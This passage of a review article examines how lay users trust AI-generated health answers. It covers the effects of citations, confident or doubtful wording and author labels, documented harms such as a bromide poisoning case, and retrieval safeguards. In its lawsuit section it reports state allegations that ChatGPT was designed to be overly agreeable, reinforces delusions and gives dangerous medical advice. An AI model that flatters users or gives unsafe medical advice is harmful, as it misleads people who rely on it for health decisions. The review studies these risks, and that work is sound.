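| Would look for more information (1 to 5) | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

Participants rated the low-accuracy answers slightly below the high-accuracy ones, so they may have noticed a difference. But they judged 87% of the low-accuracy answers valid, and on average they leaned towards following the advice. The differences in the last three rows were not statistically significant, so they don't clearly show that a poor answer made people more likely to look further. In the third experiment, the researchers attached labels at random. Labelling the AI answers as written by a doctor raised participants'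 trust in the high-accuracy ones but not in the low-accuracy ones.

An answer counted as "low accuracy" if three of the four physicians said "maybe" when asked whether it was accurate, so some of these answers may not have been clearly wrong. The participants were imagining themselves as patients, and real patients might be more careful or more desperate. GPT-3 is now very old, and its answers averaged about 40 words. Current models make fewer errors, but their answers are longer, so an error may be harder to spot.

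### What happens when people do read the pages

Participants in that study judged answers without sources, but an older experiment gave people pages to read. In *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions*, Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues (2017) asked 60 university students whether each of ten treatments helps, does not help or has inconclusive evidence. For two treatments, the students answered without help. For the other eight, they saw a page of ten search results, of which either eight were correct or eight were incorrect, and could open as many as they liked.

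Without search results, students were right 43% of the time. Mostly correct results raised this to 65%. Mostly incorrect results lowered it to 23%, even though they always included two correct pages, one of them in the top three. The mostly incorrect results also raised the share of harmful decisions, in which a student chose the opposite of the truth, from 20% to nearly 40%.

One question was whether cinnamon helps diabetes. The Cochrane evidence used in the study indicated that it does not. Six of the 12 students who answered without search results got this right, compared with nine of the 24 who saw mostly correct results and none of the 24 who saw mostly incorrect ones. The study counted "inconclusive" as wrong for every treatment, which lowers all the accuracy figures. Students were also reluctant to conclude that a treatment doesn't work. When they had search results, they chose "inconclusive"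 more often than "does not help" for unhelpful treatments.

When shown incorrect results, students who said they knew a treatment well made the right decision 34% of the time, compared with 20% for the others, but they did no better than students who had seen no results. Students who made correct decisions had opened 3.7 pages on average, compared with 3.0 for those who made harmful ones. This mildly supports opening the links, though more careful students may both open more pages and judge better.

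These students read search results rather than AI answers, but a user who checks an AI answer by opening its links is in a similar position, because the system has chosen the pages. A set of results with eight wrong pages out of ten is much worse than what an ordinary health search returns today, where most pages that give a clear answer are right. It is closer to what searches return on the hardest questions, where checking would be most useful.

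Many media literacy courses teach readers to search for a claim themselves, but two studies disagree on whether this helps. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) found in five experiments that searching online to evaluate misinformation can make people more likely to believe it. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 participants watched misleading videos and then searched the internet, after which their average rating of the videos' credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9.

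Both findings can be right, because the effect of a search depends on what it returns. Fact-checkers and health agencies wrote a great deal about false COVID-19 claims, so a search for one of those claims was likely to find a correction. The participants were also sceptical of the videos before they searched. A newer or more obscure claim may have no corrections, and most of the pages that mention it may promote it.

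### Whether clinicians catch more errors

The physicians in Shekar and colleagues' study judged the weaker answers more harshly than the lay participants did. This is circular as evidence for the common assumption that errors are harder for lay readers to notice than for clinicians, because the physicians' ratings defined which answers were weak.

Cecil and Freedman (2026) offer a better test in *Beyond Majority Vote*. They collected chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases, and asked medical professionals, students training for medical professions and AI researchers to mark the errors. GPT-5 then searched the same answers for errors. Cecil and Freedman had medical experts review 834 short sections, nearly all selected because the readers disagreed with one another or with GPT-5.

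The first readers caught only about 17% of the errors that the experts confirmed. A separate group of professional fact-checkers reviewed the same material, looking for published evidence on each section. By their verdicts, the first readers caught about 16% of the errors. The first readers rarely marked an error that the expert rejected.

These figures pool the medical professionals with the students and AI researchers, so they can't show whether the professionals missed fewer errors. The experts also had an advantage over the first readers because they saw comments pointing to the suspected errors. Even so, two experts reviewing the same section disagreed about a fifth of the time. They marked most sections as wrong, so they would often have agreed by chance, and after correcting for this, their agreement was close to zero. Some of the "missed" errors may therefore be matters of judgment.

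Knowing who wrote an answer can also sway clinicians. In an additional test by Shekar and colleagues, three physicians who knew which answers came from an AI rated them as less accurate than the doctors' answers. Six other physicians, who did not know, gave the two sets accuracy ratings that did not differ significantly. Both groups were small, however, so the contrast could partly reflect other differences between the physicians.

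Clinicians are probably better than lay readers at judging a doubtful claim once someone has pointed it out, because they can complete checks that lay readers cannot. There is much less evidence that clinicians notice errors unprompted. It is plausible that lay readers find it especially hard to check an answer, but these studies do not establish it.

### Publishers, second searches and doctors

Defenders of the checking argument can reply that lay people don't need to judge the evidence, because they can use simpler methods, such as looking at who published the page. This works when the publisher is reliable, the page is current and the answer reports it accurately. But the audits of AI answers found that cited pages often don't support the claims, and readers may miss this when they respect the publisher. Pogacar and colleagues describe an eye-tracking study in which people put less time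 and effort into evaluating search results when the sources seemed reliable.

A site's name is also little help when anyone can publish there. In Pew Research Center's data, which covered all subjects, Google's AI summaries cited Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit most often. A YouTube video may come from a teaching hospital or from someone selling supplements, so the reader has to find out who made it. She can't assume that the system has already done this, because a source's reliability had almost no effect on the models that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested.

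A second search can help a reader check an answer when good pages are easy to find. It fails when a myth dominates the results, or when she searches using the answer's wording and finds pages that repeat the same claim. It may also return another AI summary based on some of the same pages, which she could mistake for an independent opinion.

Asking a doctor or pharmacist is the best of these methods, because they can ask about the patient as well as the claim. In Yun and Bickmore's survey, 40 of the 132 methods people gave for checking search engine results involved a health professional. None of the 16 methods for checking a chatbot's answer did, though 16 is a very small number. Some people turn to AI because they can't afford a doctor or get an appointment. A doctor can correct a wrong answer whether or not it has links, so this method isn't evidence that citations protect users. It fails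 most dangerously when the answer wrongly describes a serious symptom as harmless, because a user who believes that has no reason to ask a doctor.

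## How citations and wording affect trust

A link can influence people who never open it, because an answer with links looks better researched. A confident tone or a doctor's name can have a similar effect. Trust means finding an answer or system believable, while reliance means acting on an answer, whether or not the user has said they trust it. Trust is warranted when it matches the answer's reliability, so people can trust a good answer too little or a bad one too much.

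People may act on a chatbot's medical advice even when they distrust it. Suppose a man with toothache asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen with his blood pressure tablets, and it says yes. He doubts the answer because the chatbot has been wrong before, but the pharmacies are closed and his tooth hurts, so he takes the ibuprofen. His doubt was warranted, since ibuprofen can raise blood pressure. He would count as distrustful in a survey, but the drug has the same effect on him as on someone who trusted the answer.

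### What links do to trust in AI search

In spring 2024, Li and Aral showed 4,927 US adults the answers that Google's AI had given to nine searches on subjects such as gun control and inflation (*Human Trust in AI Search*, 2025). One group saw the text presented as AI-written, and another saw the same text laid out as an ordinary search result, with a note that AI had not created it. Other groups saw the AI version with one added feature, such as reference links or coloured highlighting.

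Participants rated how accurate, believable, complete, trustworthy and unbiased each answer was, and the average gave a trust score from 1 to 7. They also rated how willing they were to share the answer with a friend.

| Comparison | Change in trust | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| AI search instead of ordinary search | −0.04 | −0.14 |
| Reference links instead of none | +0.09 | +0.12 |
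| One bad link instead of all valid links | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Uncertainty highlighting instead of none | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Only low-confidence highlights instead of both kinds | −0.34 | −0.49 |

Trust in AI search was only very slightly lower, and the difference failed one of the researchers' checks. When they repeatedly reassigned participants to groups at random in a computer simulation, a difference at least that large appeared 27% of the time. The result for sharing passed the same check.

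Reference links also had a detectable effect, but it was small. They raised trust by 0.09 points on average, as if one person in eleven had moved up by one point and nobody else had changed. More worryingly, people trusted answers with a bad link about as much as answers with only valid ones. The researchers replaced only one link in each bad version with a broken or irrelevant one, so the test doesn't show how people would react if every link were bad. People who had links spent about six seconds longer on each answer but showed no sign of noticing the bad ones.

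Li and Aral conclude that highlighting reduces trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low. Their design can't fully support this, because no group saw only green highlights, which marked high confidence. The highlights were either all orange, for low confidence, or a mixture of orange and green. If the two versions appeared about equally often, then based on the figures in the table, the mixture left trust almost unchanged and the orange-only version caused nearly all of the fall. That fall may also have been warranted, since the researchers used orange for claims that other web pages contradicted.

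Links raised trust more among people without a college degree and people who had not worked in technology. They also raised trust more among Democrats than among Republicans, although Republicans trusted AI search more overall. The effect of links did not differ significantly with how often people used AI. The researchers compared many subgroups, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

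Only one of the nine searches, "how often do adults need vaccines", was medical. Another, on whether universal healthcare would be good for people's health, was about policy. Links did not significantly raise trust in the vaccine answer, though highlighting lowered it. The finding about bad links comes entirely from non-medical searches, because the comparison of valid and bad links did not include the vaccine search. Google's original answer to that search already misreported its source. The answer limited doctors' recommendation of a tetanus booster every ten years to people aged 19 to 26, while the cited page gave a much wider age range.

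### Citations unrelated to the answer

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, attached irrelevant citations to some chatbot answers. They invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions each, on any topic. Each answer had zero, one or five citations, shown as small numbers. For some participants, the citations were the top results of a web search for the answer's text. For others, they were pages the search had found for somebody else's question.

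Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 10, was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Most of the increase came with the first citation, and the difference between one and five was not significant.

The paper reports that trust increased even when the citations were random, but the evidence for this is weak. After adjusting for age, education and other traits, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and random citations raised it by 0.27 points less, leaving them only about 0.13 points better than no citations. The 0.39 and 0.27 estimates each have a standard error of about 0.09, so a difference as small as 0.13 could easily be due to chance. The analysis also treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes every result look more certain than it is.

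Ding and colleagues borrow the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. If so, people who check an answer's citations should trust it less. The data fit this prediction, since participants gave lower ratings to the answers whose citations they checked. They checked citations on 9.8% of the answers that had them, but this overstates how often they read a source, because "checking" meant only holding the mouse over a number until a web address appeared. The experiment can't show which came first, since doubt may lead people to check, but an odd-looking address may also cause doubt.

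When people did check random citations, the benefit of including citations disappeared. They rated those answers 7.55 on average, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citations. But their trust in the chatbot's later answers did not fall.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which clickable sources made people rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones. Links may help readers who use them, even if they also reassure readers who only see them.

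### When a citation should change a reader's mind

It isn't always a mistake to trust an answer more because it has a citation. Bayes' rule shows when the increase is warranted. Suppose a reader thinks a claim has an 80% chance of being true, which is odds of 4 to 1. On seeing a citation, the reader should multiply those odds by

(share of true claims that have a citation) / (share of false claims that have a citation).

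If 60% of true claims and 60% of false claims have citations, the ratio of the two rates is 1. The odds stay at 4 to 1, and the reader should still give the claim an 80% chance of being true. If 60% of true claims have citations but only 30% of false ones do, the ratio is 2. The odds become 8 to 1, and the probability rises to 8/9, or about 89%.

The random citations in Ding and colleagues' experiment were, by design, no evidence that an answer was correct, so any increase in trust was unwarranted. How strongly citations indicate accuracy in real health answers is unknown. In the audit by Agnoli and colleagues, Google's AI Overviews with sources scored no better than those without, which suggests that citations are little or no evidence of accuracy. However, Agnoli and colleagues graded whole answers rather than single claims.

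Opening the link gives the reader better evidence. Suppose that cited pages support 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones. A reader who is 80% confident in a claim should become 92% confident if the page supports it. If the page doesn't support it, the reader's confidence should drop to 67%, but a reader who never opens the link has no reason to make that correction.

### The apparent author

A label naming the author can also change how much people trust the same text. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave 142 people answers to health questions, written either by health professionals or by GPT-4. Each participant read answers from only one of these sources, but the researchers labelled half of the answers as coming from a professional and half as coming from AI, regardless of who wrote them. Participants rated their trust on 13 items, which the researchers averaged into a score from 1 to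 5.

| | Labelled as professional | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Written by professionals | 4.01 | 3.76 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 4.07 | 3.87 |

People trusted text written by GPT-4 slightly more than text written by professionals (3.97 against 3.89), but they trusted text labelled as professional more than text labelled as AI (4.04 against 3.82), so the label had a larger effect than the author. Whether the question was about general health, symptoms or treatment made no difference, although a mistake about treatment is usually more dangerous.

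About nine in ten participants in Sun and colleagues' study were under 35, so older patients may react differently. The researchers also removed harmful answers and checked GPT-4's against the professionals' versions, so their results don't show whether a professional label would make people believe a false answer. Shekar and colleagues did include weaker answers, and found that a doctor's label raised trust only in the more accurate ones. Sun and colleagues used an explicit label and did not test links, but a link to a hospital might have a similar effect by making AI-written text look like the hospital's own advice.

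### Confident and doubtful wording

The best experiment on wording in health answers tested the effect of expressing doubt. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had adapted these answers from real Microsoft Copilot answers, and half of the adapted answers were wrong. One group saw plain answers beginning "Yes" or "No". In two other groups, half of the answers, chosen at random, began with an expression of doubt.

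| Group | Agreed with the AI (%) | Answered correctly (%) | Belief that the system is trustworthy (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9 | 63.9 | 3.90 |
| "I'm not sure, but…" | 74.8 | 72.8 | 3.86 |
| "It's not clear, but…" | 77.6 | 67.9 | 4.00 |
| No AI | 58.4 | 74.2 | not asked |

The first-person version made people agree with the AI less and made them more accurate. The impersonal version had weaker effects that were not statistically significant, so a small change in wording may matter.

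People who saw "I'm not sure" followed the AI less often and were less keen to use it again, but they rated it about as trustworthy as other participants did. Zhou and colleagues found that risk messages lowered trust but left people just as confident in their decisions about whether to rely on an answer.

The doubt was random, so it didn't indicate which answers were wrong. Participants in the first-person group searched the internet more often when an answer expressed doubt (34% versus 23%), but they were about as accurate on the confident answers as on the doubtful ones. Seeing some doubt may have made them more careful overall. This helped because the AI was wrong half the time. With a system that is usually right, random doubt could discourage people from following good advice.

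A test outside medicine suggests that confident wording can make people much more likely to rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% when it began "I'm completely sure it's". Confident wording helps readers only if confidently worded answers are right more often.

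Showing uncertainty through scores or colours has worked less well than expressing it in words. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 graduates eight hard medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and some saw uncertain words highlighted in red. None of these displays made participants more accurate than answers with no uncertainty information did. In every group, participants accepted the wrong answers at least half the time.

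Highlighting individual words even raised agreement with the AI, from 67% to 73%. This is not directly comparable with Li and Aral's apparently opposite result, because their colours showed whether other web pages agreed with a claim, while these showed the probability the model assigned to each word, which can be high even when the word is false. When each step of reasoning had a score, people clicked a link on 32% of answers, down from 56%, perhaps because they felt the checking had already been done.

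Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) found a similar misunderstanding when they interviewed eight AI users for *When Should I Trust This?* One thought "high confidence" meant the system had already double-checked its answer. In the paper's experiment with 5,151 people, confidence labels and sources had small effects on first impressions, but these effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. Participants were sceptical of medical answers whichever label they saw, so results from other topics may overstate how much a link or label affects trust in health advice.

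### From stated trust to health decisions

Most of these experiments measured what people said about an answer. Kim et al. and Villavicencio et al. came closer to measuring reliance by recording whether participants adopted the AI's answer as their own. But the questions were not about the participants' own health, and a wrong choice did them no harm. None of the experiments recorded whether someone took a drug, stopped taking one or put off seeing a doctor. To find out whether links or wording change such decisions, researchers would have to follow people who had asked about their own health.

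People's own accounts don't reliably show whether they open the sources. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants said they had based their final answer partly on reading the linked sources in 64% to 72% of cases, depending on the group, but click records show that they opened a link in only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading the link titles. One participant said that if a title gave the same answer as the AI, they assumed the answer was right.

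## What harm is documented

A wrong answer injures a user only if the user relies on it and acts on it, nobody steps in, and the act causes physical harm. Suppose an answer wrongly says that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, a blood thinner. One reader may never need a painkiller, another may ask a pharmacist first, a third may take both drugs for a week without bleeding, and a fourth may bleed badly.

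Most wrong answers probably do no physical harm, but the total could still be large. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of health answers are unsafe, one user in ten acts on an unsafe answer, a fifth of those users go uncorrected, and one in 20 of the uncorrected users is injured. That would be one injury per 20,000 answers. At least 40 million people use ChatGPT for health questions each day, so even one answer each would mean at least 2,000 injuries a day. Tests can estimate how many answers are unsafe, but there is very little evidence on how many users act on them, go uncorrected and get hurt, and no register records such injuries.

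### Five kinds of harm

Wrong treatment is the most direct kind of harm. It includes taking something dangerous, but also stopping or refusing something that works.

Delayed care is harder to see because the harm comes from a visit that didn't happen. Cha's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope in study* cites a West Health and Gallup survey in which 14% of people who used AI for health information had skipped seeing a provider because of what it told them. The article puts this at about 14 million people, but 14% of a quarter of US adults would be closer to 9 million, so the two figures may refer to different groups. Not everyone in that 14% was harmed, since some saved time and money by skipping a visit for a cold that cleared up by itself.

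An accurate answer can alarm patients needlessly, for example if it lists surgical complications but omits how rare they are. Frightened patients may then ask for scans and tests that carry their own risks.

People can also lose money on unproven therapies. The study of chatbot answers about stem cells found many links to businesses selling treatments, but it did not track purchases, so nobody knows how much users lost.

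A patient whose doctor contradicts a confident answer may lose trust in the doctor, and then ignore good advice on other matters.

Doctors report seeing most of these problems. TechTarget's *Docs say medical misinformation is on the rise* (2026) describes a survey, published in August, in which two-thirds of physicians said misinformation often makes patients more anxious. Fewer said it contributes to patients not following their treatment (49%), refusing recommended care (45%) or requesting unnecessary tests and procedures (43%), and 34% said it has often led to a breakdown in trust. These figures cover misinformation from every source, so they don't show how much of the harm comes from AI.

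The evidence on AI itself varies in strength. A randomised experiment can show how answers change people's decisions, and an audit can show how often answers are wrong, but neither tracks whether anyone is injured as a result. A medical case report can trace how one person ended up in hospital, but it can't show how common such cases are. A legal complaint is one side's account until a court tests it.

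### People deciding what care they need

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), reports the best experiment. In 2024 the team recruited 1,298 UK adults and asked each to imagine being in medical scenarios, usually two from a set of ten. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right level of care, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

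The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of them used a search engine or went directly to a trusted website, most often the National Health Service's. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group and also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Result (%) | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
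|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| Participant named one at the end | under 34.5 | under 34.5 | under 34.5 |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |
| Participant chose the right level of care | under 44.2 | under 44.2 | under 44.2 |

People using the chatbots did far worse at naming conditions than the chatbots did alone. They also did worse than the control group, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. Those odds imply that the control group succeeded less than about 48% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right level of care. About 43% of all responses on this were right, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

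Information got lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, so participants were only slightly better than chance at picking the right suggestions.

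GPT-4o gave opposite advice to two participants with the same scenario, a bleed around the brain. It told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room, advice that might have been fatal for a real patient. Both had described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly.

Cha also describes a test of 21 models that suggests why missing details matter. Researchers gave the models 29 cases from a medical reference work. Early in a case, when information was limited, the models settled too soon on a single answer and were wrong 80% of the time. They did well once they had more complete information.

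Of the three models in the experiment by Bean and colleagues, only Command R+ searched the open internet before answering. It mentioned a relevant condition to participants slightly more often than the other models did, but its users were no better than theirs at naming one or choosing the right care. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of searching, because the models differ in other ways. The researchers also did not set out to test false pages.

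The experiment provides only limited evidence of harm. It shows that chatbots failed to help people, but not that they led people to choose more dangerous care than ordinary sources did. The participants were not ill, and the scenarios covered common conditions that many of them may have recognised.

The models are also old. Newer ones would probably do better by themselves, but it is less clear that their users would. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on medical exam questions about a scenario's conditions while the people using it scored below 20%. Simulated patients also poorly predicted how real people would do. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and its scores across scenarios were unrelated to those of real people.

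### How often answers could cause harm

In an audit published in BMJ Open in April 2026, two experts rated 30% of chatbot answers to health questions somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026). Nicholas Tiller, a researcher at the Lundquist Institute in California, and his colleagues had asked five chatbots 50 questions each in February 2025. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* explains that an answer counted as problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay user to an ineffective treatment, or to harm if they followed it without professional guidance.

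Those percentages come from questions written to push chatbots towards bad advice, so they don't apply to ordinary health questions. The researchers chose subjects prone to misinformation (cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance). One question assumed that raw milk has health benefits and asked how much to drink to get them. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. The researchers acknowledge that their approach may have overstated the problem.

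The release also reports that 29 of Grok's 50 answers were highly problematic. That would leave only 20 highly problematic answers among the other four chatbots combined, which is hard to reconcile with the release's statement that quality did not differ significantly among the five. The 29 may include answers rated somewhat problematic.

PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* lists the versions tested as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5, all now very old. Tiller's team says that chatbots do not access live data by default, so most of the answers probably came from training rather than retrieved pages. That makes the audit weak evidence about answers drawn from the web. Agnoli and colleagues' audit of Google's overviews, which counted claims that physicians had warned against, is more relevant to such answers.

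Audits of more ordinary questions give lower figures. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that when Draelos and colleagues tested four chatbots on patients' requests for medical advice, the share of unsafe answers was 5% for Claude and 13% for GPT-4o and Llama. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* tested newer products on a wrist injury. Eight of 44 answers contained something inaccurate or misleading, but none met the researchers' criterion for potentially harmful advice. All eight came from Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity. These results are mildly reassuring at best, because the study collected only 11 answers per product and covered an injury that rarely threatens life.

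### Google's summaries

The Guardian's January 2026 reports directly concern retrieval because they are about AI Overviews. According to Search Engine Journal, the newspaper ran various health searches and showed the overviews to charities, medical experts and patient groups, several of whom found misleading or incorrect guidance.

One overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and said following it could be really dangerous. People with the disease often struggle to keep their weight up, and cutting out fat could leave them too weak for treatment.

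Google disputed the reporting, saying that many of the examples came from incomplete screenshots and that the "vast majority" of AI Overviews are factual and helpful. eWeek's *Google Scales Back AI Search Summaries Following Health Risk Backlash* adds that an internal review found "high quality websites" behind many of the answers. Even if that is right, the answers may still have been unsafe. Reputable pages on healthy eating recommend limiting some fats, so a system could draw on good sources and still give that advice to a patient for whom it is wrong.

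Google removed the overviews for some searches about liver tests, but eWeek reports that slightly different search terms still produced the same summaries. The Guardian's reports are best read as a small audit of hand-picked searches. They document answers that could hurt someone and include experts' explanations of how, but they don't trace any injury to an overview.

### The man who replaced salt with bromide

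*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes the best-documented injury, a case of bromide poisoning. A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department believing his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold.

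He had bromism, or bromide poisoning, which was common in the early twentieth century, when many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He recovered over a three-week hospital stay and was still well, without medication, two weeks after leaving.

As he improved, he told the doctors that he had read about the harmful effects of table salt (sodium chloride) and was surprised to find advice only on cutting down sodium. He had studied nutrition at college and decided to cut out chloride as an experiment. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

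The record covers every step from answer to injury except the answer itself, which is missing because the patient's doctors had no access to the conversation. He believed what he had read, acted on it with nobody to stop him, and was seriously ill by the time he reached a hospital. His doctors say he had read that bromide can replace chloride, though probably for other purposes, such as cleaning. If so, the answer may have been true in its original context and misled him only when he applied it to food.

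When the doctors themselves asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, the response included bromide. It also included a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account plausible but does not confirm it. No one can know whether he would have found sodium bromide some other way.

Nothing in the case report indicates that ChatGPT retrieved web pages. From the timeline, the doctors think the patient used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, but without a record of the conversation nobody can tell whether the answer drew on any web page. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) criticises newspaper headlines for sensationalising the case. According to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, an OpenAI spokesperson said in 2025 that the company was working to reduce the risks of using its services and was training its products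 to encourage users to seek professional advice.

### The attorneys general and OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourages people to harm themselves or others. They also accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about these risks, and want changes to the product, penalties and damages.

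Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the states behind the eight suits coordinated, share the same counsel and filed complaints with large identical passages, so the suits are not eight separate investigations that reached the same conclusion.

The most serious medical allegation comes from an earlier suit by Iowa. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that the state's petition cites parents who say ChatGPT told their teenage son that a combination of drugs was safe, and that taking it led to his death. No court has yet found the parents' allegation to be true.

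*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI's response to the lawsuit, which says that the company has "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it will keep adding safeguards with the help of experts. The response also calls for industry-wide policies. Marc Levy (2026) of the Associated Press reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the version for teenagers has safeguards designed to reduce exposure to content about self-harm, violence and eating disorders. These replies mostly concern young users and contain little about the accuracy of medical advice.

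The states blame the chatbot's agreeable manner and a lack of warnings, not false information on web pages. Even if they won on every claim, the case would therefore provide little evidence about the risks of drawing answers from web pages.

### Whether chatbots are the main source

Many doctors blame other sources more than AI for medical misinformation. In the survey that TechTarget describes, 85% of physicians blamed social media, 74% blamed word of mouth, and 74% blamed influencers. Only a third said that AI frequently contributes. Asked for the single biggest driver, 48% named social media and 3% named AI chatbots.

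This is good evidence about what doctors notice, but they may miss some cases. They don't see people who stayed at home because of a chatbot's answer, and the patients they do see may not say, or know, where they got an idea. The categories also overlap, since 57% of the physicians blamed search engines, which now put AI-written answers above their results.

Another 49% of the physicians surveyed said that AI sometimes contributes, so about four in five see at least some effect. The share who said misinformation influences their patients a great deal rose from 24% in 2025 to 31% in 2026. More people were using AI for health over that period, but the survey can't show whether one caused the other.

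Chatbots also help people who might otherwise go without information because they have no regular doctor or can't get an appointment. They are available at night, cost little or nothing and can explain a term as many times as the user asks. Bean and colleagues mention the hope that chatbots could bring medical expertise to more people and relieve overburdened health services. But information only improves health if people make better decisions with it, and participants in the experiment did not make better decisions.

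### Compared with what

The harm an answer does depends partly on what the user would have done without it. Telling a man with chest pain that he has indigestion could kill him if he would otherwise have called an ambulance. If he would have ignored the pain anyway, the same answer changes nothing, but a better one could save him.

Evidence conflicts on how chatbots compare with clinicians, which matters for people who would otherwise have seen a doctor. In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, a study of questions about weight-loss surgery, raters judged 17.3% of experts' answers incorrect, compared with 5.4% of chatbots' answers. They judged 9.8% of experts' answers potentially harmful or misleading, compared with about 2.7% of chatbots' answers. But they also counted an answer as incorrect if it left out key information, which favours longer answers. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*,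 physicians outperformed ChatGPT on real questions about medication, even though their typical answer was shorter (77 words against 186).

Both studies compare written answers. In a consultation, a doctor can also examine patients, ask about symptoms they didn't think to mention, and follow up if the treatment fails. The chatbot users in Bean and colleagues' experiment often left out important details, so comparing written answers probably understates what patients lose by skipping the visit.

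For most people, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is an ordinary search. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues found that models answer yes-or-no health questions correctly more often than search results do. But when people had to describe their symptoms and interpret the reply, those using chatbots chose the right care about as often as those using their usual sources, and were worse at naming the condition. This may be partly because the British participants could use a good, free national health website. Someone whose usual source is social media might gain more from a chatbot.

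For people with no doctor and no good website, the relevant comparison is between AI answers and no help at all, and this comparison has the least evidence. Bean and colleagues had no group that answered without help. Pogacar and colleagues did, but they tested search results instead of AI answers. Their students did better than with no help when most of the results were correct, and worse when most were wrong. If AI answers have similar effects, people with no other source of advice could gain the most from a system that retrieves good pages, but they would have nobody to correct the errors if it retrieved bad ones.

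## Safeguards in retrieval and answer writing

Lay readers often miss errors in AI answers, so they depend heavily on safeguards applied before they see an answer. Developers can add these at every step, from choosing which pages the system may search to deciding whether it should answer at all. But researchers have tested only some of these safeguards on false health claims, and have tested others on trustworthy medical texts or on subjects outside medicine.

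| Safeguard | Fault it addresses | What researchers tested it on |
|---|---|---|
| Searching only vetted sources | Repeating a wrong source | True and false claims about COVID-19 |
| Ranking by credibility and accuracy | Repeating a wrong source | Health pages, some of them misleading |
| Pooling several pages | Repeating a wrong source | Helpful and harmful health pages |
| Finding and showing contradictions | Leaving out a dispute | Medical abstracts and general documents |
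| Rating credibility first | Repeating a wrong source | General questions, and false notices about payments and schedules |
| Checking and rewriting statements | Misreporting and invention | Cancer and neurology questions, with trusted guidelines |
| Declining to answer | Invention | Questions about medicines, and medical exam questions |

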